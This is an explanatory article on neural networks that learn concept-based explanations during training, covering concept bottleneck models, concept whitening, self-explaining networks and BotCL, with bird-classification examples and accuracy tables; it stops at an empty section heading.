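# Neural networks that learn concept-based explanations during training, and their need for labelled or self-supervised concepts

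## What it means for a network to learn its own explanation

A self-explaining neural network is a machine-learning model trained to give a reason along with each answer. In the concept-based kind, the reason is a short list of properties that a person can recognise. A network that identifies bird species might report a striped chest and a short beak, and derive the answer "sparrow" from those properties. Researchers have built such networks since the late 2010s, mostly for images. The usual alternative is to train an ordinary network first and apply a separate explanation method later. The main doubt about self-explaining networks concerns where their concepts come from.

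### Classifiers, representations and concepts

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, are learned during training, not set by a programmer. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network in two parts. An encoder η turns the photograph x into a list of numbers z = η(x), the network's internal representation of it. A second function g turns z into a prediction ŷ = g(z).

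Training needs a collection of photographs labelled with the correct species name y. A loss function L(ŷ, y) is large for bad predictions and small for good ones. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters of η and g many thousands of times to lower the average loss. Nothing in this procedure refers to chests or beaks. One of the numbers in z may track stripes on the chest, or just as well some mixture of plumage, foliage and the angle of the light. If both versions separate the species equally well, the loss is the same.

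A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, together with the number or vector that represents it inside the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write this as a pair, c = (z_c, m_c), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The variable z_c is part of the model's computation, and someone can change it to change the output, while m_c describes in ordinary language what the variable represents. For the sparrow, m_c might be "striped chest" and z_c a value of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both parts are necessary because the description alone would describe only the photograph, not the model's computation, and the variable alone would be an unexplained number.

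Other authors use the word more loosely. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) applies it to frequent patterns in the training data, which may have more or less meaning to a person. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, survey the field with bird classification as their running example, and they find four usages:

- attributes that people define in advance, such as "beak";
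- clusters of similar examples that the network forms, such as a group of green birds;
- prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them, such as the hooked beak in one parrot photograph;
- phrases from a written description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers".

The loose usage is a problem because it counts a cluster as a concept before anyone has checked what its members have in common. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues more strictly that a representation is interpretable only to the extent that the person receiving it can understand it. On that view, no one can show that a variable is a concept by inspecting the network alone.

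### One sparrow, explained in two ways

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network after training. For images, a common choice is the saliency map. When a network correctly labels a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the method computes how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score for "clay-colored sparrow", and it shows the pixels with the largest effect as the brightest. The brightest pixels might cover the bird's head and chest.

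Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cautions that such a map applies only to the exact image it was made for, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the more basic objection that the map shows which part of the image the network uses but not how the network uses it. Rudin prints two maps for a single photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Likewise, a map that highlights the sparrow's chest could come from a network that responds to stripes, to colour, or to the outline of the bird against the branch.

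Post hoc methods can also work with concepts. Poeta and colleagues describe one of the best known, T-CAV, which starts with a set of example images that show a property, such as a striped chest, and a set that do not. It fits a simple linear classifier that separates the two sets inside the finished network's representation. It then measures whether shifting the representation towards "striped chest" would raise the score for a given species. This gives an explanation in words that a birdwatcher would use. However, the network was not trained on these concepts, and Poeta and colleagues name as the main drawback of all such methods that nothing guarantees the network uses them. T-CAV's first step relies on a probe, a small classifier, and Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can detect a property in the representation with perfect accuracy even when the network does not use that property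 in its predictions. T-CAV partly addresses this problem by also measuring how sensitive the score is to the property.

A network with a built-in explanation produces it in the same computation as its prediction. Rudin gives the example of a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that classifies a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The network contains a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training photographs that it selected as typical of each species. Given a new photograph, it finds regions that resemble those prototypes. For the sparrow, it matches the head, the throat, the feathers, and the area of the abdomen and leg. It multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each species, and returns the species with the highest total. The matches and weights are the explanation, and the network used them to compute the label. Concept bottleneck models work the same way,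 but with named properties instead of parts of photographs.

The terminology is inconsistent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable", "explainable-by-design" and "self-interpretable" as names for the same thing.

Explanations of either sort can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the network classified a bird as a clay-colored sparrow. A global explanation concerns a whole class or the whole model, such as which properties count towards that species. Sarkar and colleagues point out that learned concepts can serve for both. A user can look up which concepts are most active on one image or across all the images of a class.

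### The case for building the explanation in

Suppose that the saliency map for the sparrow highlights a twig instead of the bird. The method may have misdescribed a sound network, or the network may really rely on the twig because most of the sparrows in its training photographs were perched on one. Sarkar and colleagues say they join explanation and prediction because, when a post hoc explanation goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the method or the model is at fault. Rudin describes this as having to "troubleshoot two models rather than one". If the prototype network matched the twig, the fault would be in the network itself, since the match is a step in its computation.

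Rudin also argues against explaining a model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, so if the original is still needed, the imitation must sometimes fail. An imitation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.

Even if the two models agree closely on the answers, they may reach them in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with other factors, such as age and criminal history, so ProPublica's finding describes its own linear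 model and may not hold for COMPAS.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the network. Causal tests, in which a researcher alters one component of a network and observes how the output changes, don't rely on an imitation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that favours built-in methods, acknowledges that such tests partly avoid this problem.

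Lipton supports built-in interpretability less fully than some citations suggest. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, cite Lipton beside Rudin as stressing its importance. Lipton does warn that people can tune post hoc explanations, deliberately or not, until they are plausible and misleading. But Lipton also says that such explanations can be useful without describing the mechanism, and that they don't reduce predictive performance. Lipton observes that people may well explain their own decisions this way. Poeta and colleagues add that a post hoc method is the only option for an existing model that no one may alter.

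Researchers disagree about whether built-in explanations reduce accuracy. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth and reports that the prototype networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. Poeta and colleagues report a loss of up to 3.5% for the same design, which would be tolerable for identifying birds but perhaps less so for medical use.

A built-in explanation also covers only part of the network. When a network scores "striped chest" at 0.9 and derives the species from that and a few other scores, a person can follow the last step. But the concept encoder, which computes the 0.9 from pixels, may be as opaque as any other network, so Ji and colleagues recommend examining it with post hoc methods. Madsen and colleagues likewise say that they guarantee answers to specified questions about a prediction and do not claim that people can understand the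 whole model. A built-in explanation can therefore be faithful to how the network computed the answer from its concepts even if "striped chest" is a poor description of what the 0.9 measures. The quality of that description depends largely on how the network learned the concept.

### Where the concepts come from

Sarkar and colleagues open their 2022 paper, presented at the major computer-vision conference CVPR, by saying that self-explaining models learn "latent concept-based explanations implicitly during training" and so need no post hoc explanation method. "Latent" means that the concepts are variables inside the network, and "implicitly" means that they form while the network learns its task.

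Similar terms also describe post hoc methods, which explain a model after it has been trained. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method for language models that have already learned their task. The method collects the vector that the model computes for each occurrence of a word and groups similar vectors into clusters, called "latent concepts". It uses 400 clusters for classifying sentiment in film reviews. One cluster might hold "trump" as a verb and another "Trump" as a family name. To explain a prediction, the method finds the words that mattered most, assigns each to a cluster, and prompts ChatGPT to describe what the cluster's members share with the input. The language model does not learn to explain its own predictions.

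For networks that do learn concepts in training, there are three possible sources.

The most direct method is concept annotation, which labels each training example with the concepts present in it. For instance, someone marks whether each bird photograph shows a striped chest, a hooked beak and so on, and an extra term in the loss penalises the network when its concept values disagree with these labels. A language model can also supply the labels, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) still classes such methods as supervised.

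Self-supervision takes its training signal from the data themselves. Sarkar and colleagues, for example, rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle from its concept values. Another common task is to reconstruct the input from those values, which pushes the network to keep information about what the image contains. Reconstruction is also a form of self-supervision, though many authors call a network trained this way "unsupervised" because no one has labelled its concepts.

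Designers can also reserve a small layer for concepts and train the network only on task labels, such as species names, in the hope that useful concepts will form in that layer because they help with the task. Concepts learned without annotation, whether this way or through self-supervision, have no names, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common.

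### The objection

These definitions are enough to state the usual objection to the whole approach as an argument.

1. Task labels alone do not give a network's concepts a meaning that people can recognise.
2. That meaning must therefore come from concept annotation or from self-supervision.
3. Annotation and suitable self-supervision are available mainly for images and similar inputs.
4. So networks that learn concept-based explanations during training are confined to images and similar inputs.

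Several authors support premise 1. Sinha and Zhang write that when a model forms concepts without concept labels, interpreting them is "left to stakeholders to figure out", and they rate such models as less trustworthy for that reason. According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), post hoc probes used without labels have a similar problem, because they find concepts that are important for the model but that people cannot necessarily interpret. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier theoretical work showing that a completely unsupervised method cannot derive meaningful features unless a suitable assumption is built into it.

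Supervised methods need concept labels for every training example, on top of the task labels, and Sinha and Zhang describe the human effort involved as enormous. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (2024) calls manual annotation impossible for even a moderately large dataset, and adds that it limits the network to concepts people have already thought of. Sarkar and colleagues note that most datasets contain no concept labels, so they use self-supervision as a low-effort substitute.

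The evidence for premise 3 is mostly counts of existing models. Poeta and colleagues reviewed papers from 2017 to July 2023 and tabulated 26 networks with built-in concepts. Of these, 24 accept images, a few alongside other kinds of data, and two accept only text. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) identified just one previous self-explaining concept model for language.

Ji and colleagues suggest why inputs other than images are harder. Text is sequential and symbolic, and has no spatial layout in which to locate concepts. For graphs, such as the structure of a molecule, designers have tended to explain predictions by substructures instead of predefined concepts. Some self-supervised tasks also depend on images. For example, guessing how an image has been rotated has no obvious counterpart for a row of blood-test results.

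Premise 1 concerns what training on a task can produce, and premise 2 adds that there is no other source of meaning. Premise 3, by contrast, describes the available data and methods. These can change from year to year, and the count by Poeta and colleagues stops in mid-2023.

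## Concepts learned from human labels

The concept bottleneck model is the standard design for learning from concept annotation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design, but systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first and the answer second. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether a modern network could predict attributes first and still match the accuracy of ordinary networks.

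### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary network and resize one of its layers to hold exactly one number per concept. The layers up to that point form the concept encoder, which turns a photograph into concept values. The layers after it form the task predictor, which turns those values into a species. The concept values are a bottleneck because they are the task predictor's only input. Each training example includes a photograph, a species name and a list of concept labels, but the trained model takes only a photograph as input.

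Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a small model of this kind to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows. They illustrate it with a bird whose striped chest the concept encoder misses. Such a case is easy to follow with three concepts and some invented numbers. Suppose that the task predictor is linear, so it multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

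score = 4 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 3 × (warm-coloured eyebrow) − 1

A positive score means "Savannah sparrow" and a negative score means "Le Conte's sparrow". The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of "Savannah sparrow".

The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm-coloured eyebrow, so the correct concept values are 1, 1 and 0. The concept encoder returns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The score is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.7, which gives a 33% probability of "Savannah sparrow", so the model wrongly predicts "Le Conte's sparrow".

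A birdwatcher who sees the stripes can intervene by replacing the 0.1 with 1. The concept encoder does not run again. The task predictor recomputes the score as 4 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 1 = 2.9, which raises the probability to 95% and changes the answer to "Savannah sparrow". The sum also shows that the mistake came mainly from the missed chest stripes, which lowered the score by 3.6, while the errors in the other two values together lowered it by 1.1.

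An intervention changes only the model's value for a concept. In a medical example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may help a model predict the severity of arthritis even if swelling does not cause arthritis. Correcting the value for swelling can then improve the prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor reduced the swelling.

### Three ways to train it

The loss has a part for the task and a part for the concepts:

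total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The designer chooses the positive constant λ, which sets how much the concepts count. Both parts commonly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For the sparrow, the task loss is 1.10 and the three concept losses are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.36, which add up to 2.88. With λ = 1, the total is about 4.0, mostly from the concepts. With λ = 0.01, the total is 1.13, so training would adjust the model almost entirely to predict the species and do little to correct the missed stripes.

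Joint training adjusts both parts of the model at once to lower this total. Sequential training first fits the concept encoder to the concept labels, then trains the task predictor on the finished encoder's outputs. Independent training fits the encoder the same way but trains the task predictor on the human concept labels, so the two parts are combined only after training.

These schemes prepare the task predictor differently for concept values such as 0.1 and 0.8. In independent training, the predictor is trained only on labels of 0 or 1. In sequential training, it is trained on the encoder's actual output and may give less weight to a concept that the encoder often misses. In joint training, the species labels also influence the concept values. This can improve accuracy, but it may also cause leakage, where a value carries information beyond what its concept's name describes. As λ approaches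 zero, joint training becomes ordinary training without concepts, and as λ grows very large, it approaches sequential training.

### Results on knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first used 36,369 records of knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have or are at risk of knee arthritis. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, and its ten concepts were signs that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a standard network without the concept loss.

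| Model | X-rays: root mean square error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (using a probe) |

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. Radiologists use these same signs when they assign the grade, so the concepts cover most of what the task requires. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two schemes' error rates were over six points higher. When Koh and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained standard network, it got nearly three times as many concept values wrong as the models trained with concepts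 (last column), which supports training with concepts over looking for them afterwards.

Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who always knows the correct concept value. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its task predictor had trained on true values. Corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01, because its concept values no longer matched the labels well. A linear task predictor gained less from corrections than one with three layers, and they could not explain why.

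In the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. They call these results optimistic because a real expert makes mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then changed which background went with which species for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in 48% to 50%. Because several species share each concept, a concept such as "black wing" appeared against several kinds of background during training, so the background was a less reliable clue to the concept than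 to the species.

In the standard design, a correction changes only the concept that the user corrects. But a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too, so learning about one should change the estimate of the other. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a model that learns typical combinations of concepts and estimates how well each combination fits the photograph. When a user corrects one concept, the model re-estimates how likely each combination is and updates the remaining concepts to match. It identified 72.4% of CUB species correctly, against 67.5% for a standard bottleneck model, and it gained more from corrections than the other models in the comparison. Both figures are lower than the 80% that Koh and colleagues reached with joint training, but researchers use different image networks for the concept encoder, so accuracies are best compared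 within one study.

### Concept whitening

Training a concept bottleneck model requires images that have both concept labels and task labels. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, take their concept examples from a separate dataset, so the task images don't need concept labels. Their main task was to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, in the Places365 dataset. To teach the network "bed" and "airplane", they cropped these objects out of MS COCO, a photograph dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object.

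The method changes one layer inside the network. That layer describes each image by a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Whitening moves and rescales the cloud of points so that every axis has an average of zero and the same spread, and no two axes are correlated. Any rotation of the cloud preserves these properties, so the method can look for the rotation that gives the "bed" pictures the highest average value on the first axis, the "airplane" pictures the highest average on the second, and so on. During training, the network learns from scene labels, and after every 20 batches of images the method updates the rotation using the concept pictures.

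Whitening matters because an ordinary network tends to represent different concepts in similar directions. Chen and colleagues measured how similar the representations of different objects were, relative to the similarity among pictures of the same object. The average was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 in one with an added concept loss, and 0.35 in one with whitening. After a single extra pass through the training data, four common networks with whitening stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy on Places365.

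The explanation is weaker than in a bottleneck model, however, because only a few axes have names and the rest of the network can use all of them, so the prediction does not depend on the named concepts alone. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the importance of a concept by shuffling its values among the images and measuring how much the loss rises. By this measure, "airplane" mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. An axis can also capture less than its name suggests. In an early layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object against a blue background. Chen and colleagues add that uncorrelated axes may suit some concepts poorly, since concepts such as airplanes and sky often appear together.

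They also tried the method on 9,058 images of skin lesions. The two concepts were "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across", which they chose because the image archive already recorded that information.

### What the labels cost

Labelling every concept in a dataset takes a lot of work. Caltech, which publishes the CUB bird dataset, lists 312 yes-or-no attributes for each of the 11,788 images, or about 3.7 million labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, provided the labels. According to Koh and colleagues, each image was labelled by one worker without expert knowledge of birds.

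Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the other common benchmark, needed far less labelling. It has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. All images of the same kind of animal share the same attribute values, so the whole dataset needs only 50 × 85 = 4,250 values. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), which hosts the dataset, takes these from an existing table of animals and their properties. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which introduced AwA2, kept the animals and attributes of an earlier dataset and collected new photographs, so the new images required no new concept labels.

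In medicine, the cost of labelling a concept depends on who can recognise it. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a set of chest X-rays with 13 attributes. Anyone can spot a fracture or a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some other attributes require a radiologist. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to examine an image may need little extra time to note the concepts, and that labelling them can be cheaper than recruiting more patients.

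Even so, their own X-ray labels had gaps. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most of the signs only in people who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee, so the researchers recorded the signs as absent in everyone else. They also removed eight of the 18 signs, including cysts, because these were absent from at least 95% of the training data and, even with labels, were too rare for the model to learn reliably.

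### How well the labels match the images

The CUB workers often disagreed. For example, one might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If the workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112. Most later work on CUB uses these labels. Because every bird of a species has the same labels, a bird seen from behind may be labelled "striped breast", and a brown female may share the labels of a colourful male. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes the same limitation in AwA2, where all zebra images have the same concept labels.

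In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with the labels workers originally gave each image. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to 84% when labels the workers were unsure of are excluded, so doubtful answers do not explain most of the mismatch. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent, usually because most birds of that species lack it. The reverse, as with the hidden striped breast, is less common. The workers also made errors, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible.

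These figures affect how to interpret the low concept error that Koh and colleagues reported. An encoder that reproduced exactly what the workers saw in each photograph would agree with the concept labels assigned to each species only 82% of the time, but bottleneck models reach about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such high scores are possible only if the encoder predicts what is typical of the species. A model that recognised the species and looked up its concepts in a table would score 100% without detecting any of those concepts in the photograph.

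They also trained bottleneck models on both kinds of label. Although the species labels are less accurate, the model trained on them identified 72.6% of species correctly, compared with 58.2% for the model trained on image labels. To see which part of the bird mattered, they built another model in which each concept value depends on one small patch of the image. When this model learned from species labels, the decisive patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, compared with 59% and 46% when it learned from image labels. The species labels thus gave worse concepts, since the model often judged the body, wings and tail by looking at the head, which is a good clue to the species.

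Saralajew and colleagues gave simple classifiers the workers' labels for each image, without the photograph, and the best one named 37.5% of species correctly. They treat this as a rough reference point, since the labels contain errors and yes-or-no answers leave out detail. Still, bottleneck models achieve about twice that accuracy, so much of their accuracy must come from information that is not in the labels.

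### Wrong labels and missing labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of random errors by flipping a chosen share of the labels before training. The table gives the accuracy on each dataset. Its third column gives the accuracy on CUB when a simulated expert corrected every concept value after training.

| Labels flipped | CUB | CUB, all concepts corrected | AwA2 |
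|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

With a 20% error rate, most of the birds labelled as having a striped chest would not have one, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio at about nine absent labels for each present one. Out of 100 labels in that ratio, flipping 20% of each kind leaves eight correct "present" labels and creates 18 false ones.

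About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted these concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. They were also the most useful concepts, since the five with the most influence on the prediction all belonged to this group in 189 of the 200 species.

Random flips are a harsh test because real errors follow patterns. In CUB, the concept labels assigned to each species disagree with those assigned to individual images about 18% of the time, close to the 20% in the table, but models trained on the species-level labels identify species well. The errors in these labels are the same for every bird of a species, so the labels still distinguish one species from another. Park and colleagues tested several newer designs with random flips, and all lost both concept accuracy and task accuracy as the share of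 flipped labels rose.

Park and colleagues found that a person can repair some of the damage by correcting the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, ten such corrections per image raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, while ten random corrections raised it to 62%. A training method that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its parameters added about three more points. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss and finds that corrections then generally help more when the training labels contain errors. Both approaches still need a person to correct individual predictions.

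Wrong labels do more harm than missing ones, because they push training in the wrong direction rather than merely providing no guidance. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) studies models that several organisations train together, each with labels for only some of the concepts. The researchers removed or corrupted 30%, 60% or 90% of the available labels. The models still performed well with labels missing, but wrong labels reduced their performance more.

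Developers can save money by labelling concepts in only some of the images. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses concept labels for 10% or 40% of the data and estimates the rest from the similarity between images and concepts. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) also uses outlines that people draw to show where each concept appears. When every image had concept labels, outlines on 5% of the images were enough for the model to locate concepts better than the strongest competing method on all six datasets. When the researchers limited concept labels to the same small share of images, the outlines still helped the model find the right region, but it recognised concepts more accurately as the share of labelled images grew.

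## Concepts learned without concept labels

A network trained with task labels but no concept labels has no target values for its concepts, so designers add loss terms that reward properties they expect good concepts to have.

### The self-explaining neural network

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed the design that most later work builds on. It starts from a linear model, which people can follow because each weighted input contributes separately to the output. For photographs, however, the inputs are pixels, and no single set of weights suits every photograph.

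They therefore make two changes. A concept encoder h turns the input x into a few concept values, h(x). A second network, θ, computes a weight for each concept, called its relevance, and does so afresh for every input. The output is the sum of the products:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

A classifier computes one such sum per class and returns the class with the highest sum. The explanation is the list of concept values with their relevances. Here "striped chest" can count heavily for one bird and hardly at all for another, whereas in a bottleneck model with a linear task predictor it has the same weight for every bird.

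This freedom creates a loophole. If h₁(x) were always 1, then θ₁(x) could be an entire ordinary image classifier, and the explanation would be accurate but empty. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a stability penalty to discourage this:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is how fast the output changes with each pixel, and Jₕ(x) is how fast each concept value does. When the image changes slightly, the output can change because the concept values change or because the relevances do. The penalty subtracts the first effect and measures the second. Keeping the penalty small makes the network behave almost like a linear model around each input, so similar images get similar relevances. In the loophole case, the concept value never changes, so the penalty would apply to the network's whole response to the image.

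The stability penalty doesn't determine what the concepts are. For that, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three goals: the concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input, a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe it, and people should understand them immediately. For the first goal, they add a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from h(x), and a reconstruction loss that measures its error. For the second, they push most concept values towards zero. The third goal has no loss term. The total is:

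task loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction loss

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network was 99.1% accurate without the stability penalty and 98.7% accurate with the strongest one. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it was 78.6% accurate, about normal for a network of its size. Its relevances varied much less between similar inputs than popular post hoc explanations did.

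The concepts were fairly crude. One digit concept responded mostly to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. The CIFAR-10 concepts mainly captured dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This is useful to know, but it concerns the background colour rather than a feature of the animal, such as antlers. In tests on tabular data, including the COMPAS records, the researchers used the input columns directly as concepts, so the network learned only the relevances.

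Reconstruction losses favour whatever takes up the most space in an image. A common version adds up the squared error of every pixel, so a wide stretch of road counts for more than a small red light. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang describe a test on dashboard-camera images where the background dominated the learned concepts and the network overlooked traffic lights.

### BotCL: comparing images of the same class

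In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that reconstructing an image from its concepts suits only images with a regular layout. A handwritten 7 almost always has its sharp corner at the top right, so a list of its strokes is nearly enough to redraw it. But a bird can be anywhere in a photograph, and a value for "yellow head" does not give the head's position.

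Their network, BotCL, learns one vector for each concept and compares it with every position in the image. This produces an attention map that shows where the concept appears. BotCL adds up the map and converts the total into a single value between 0 and 1. A linear layer then computes the class scores from these values alone, so they form a true bottleneck. The training loss has five terms:

- The classification loss rewards correct class predictions.
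- The contrastive loss rewards similar concept values for two images of the same class and different values for two images of different classes. For digits, a reconstruction loss can take its place.
- The consistency loss compares the regions where a concept is active in different images and rewards similarity, so that one concept doesn't mark a beak in one photograph and a branch in another.
- The distinctiveness loss penalises two concepts whose regions look alike on average, so that different concepts cover different parts.
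- The quantisation loss pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so that a concept is either present or absent.

The table shows the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured. "ImageNet" means 200 classes from a large photograph collection, and "Shapes" is an artificial dataset in which combinations of five shapes define the classes.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet | MNIST | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
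| Standard network | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Self-explaining neural network | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| BotCL with reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL with contrast | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Contrast was clearly better for photographs, and reconstruction was slightly better for digits. With more than 200 classes, BotCL became less accurate than a standard network. The number of concepts also needs tuning for each dataset, and training tended to fail when there were many concepts.

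The artificial shapes provided a known answer to check the concepts against. With 15 concepts, BotCL covered the five shapes well, but a single concept often covered several shapes. Its purity score, which is highest when each concept covers only one shape, was 0.74. Simple clustering of the image features scored 0.98, but a classifier using those clusters was only 75% accurate. Training on class labels favours any concept that helps tell the classes apart, which can include a mixture of two shapes.

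Wang and colleagues describe the contrastive loss as self-supervision, but it uses the same class labels as the classification loss. It therefore adds a constraint on how the concept values should reflect an image's class, but no new information about the images. When they varied the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses, accuracy on photographs hardly changed. They suggest that the choice of concepts may be highly arbitrary, since different sets can classify about equally well.

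### Comparing altered copies of one image

A contrastive loss can also work without class labels. In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang make several altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The loss is lower when copies of the same image have similar concept values and copies of different images have different ones. Training therefore favours a concept that responds to a chair's legs in every copy over one that depends on the chair's exact framing.

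The choice of alterations therefore affects which concepts the network can learn. If the copies vary in colour, training discourages concepts such as "reddish-brown belly", even when they help identify birds. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) use unaltered images in their contrastive method because they don't want to decide in advance which differences the concepts should ignore, and they found that this worked best.

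Sinha, Xiong and Zhang keep the concept values, relevances and reconstruction loss of the original self-explaining network. They add a small network that predicts the class directly from the concept values, to favour concepts that matter for the task. Two more loss terms use class labels. One pulls each image's concept values towards a prototype, which is the average for its class across images from two sources, such as photographs and clip art. The other encourages images of the same class and source to have similar concept values.

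The aim was to learn concepts that carry over from a source with many training images to one with few. When training used many artworks of office objects and few clip art images, the full method identified 58.7% of the clip art correctly, compared with 52.5% for the original self-explaining network and 54.0% for a standard network. The gain was under one percentage point for many other pairs of sources, and for some the method did slightly worse than the standard network.

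The researchers also measured how many concepts two images of the same class share, as a fraction of all the concepts found in either. On pictures of objects, the original design scored between 0.21 and 0.31, so its explanations for two alarm clocks might have little in common. The full method scored between 0.47 and 0.71, about the same as BotCL. Adding the contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of images, changed these scores by at most 0.02 once the prototypes were in place.

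### A rotation that the losses cannot detect

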